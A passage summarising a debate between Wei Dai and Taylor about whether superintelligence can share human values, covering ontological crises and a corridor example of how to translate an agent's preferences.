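Wei Dai told Taylor that her view was in practice much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's. He thought alignment was as important as ever, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and people could accept only some of those values. Taylor disagreed. She thinks people have less influence over the distant future than Yudkowsky hopes, and that superintelligence can't share people's current values because those values would not survive the translation. She doesn't consider aligning superintelligence with human values a priority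 and doesn't support Yudkowsky's call to halt AI development. She would rather people thought about modest increases in intelligence, such as those from current AI tools, and tried to limit how much their values drift along the way.

Dai replied that Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory solution to ontological crises was very weak evidence that none exists. He thought there might be a general method for moving from any ontology to any other, and he wanted humanity to keep its options open until someone had found out. Taylor answered that one could choose the translation that distorts the old ontology least, but that the choice of how to measure distortion would itself be a preference. In the corridor example, two programmers may agree on how many places there are but disagree about where the agent should stand. One may want it to keep its distance from the left end, while the other wants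 it to stay next to the right end.
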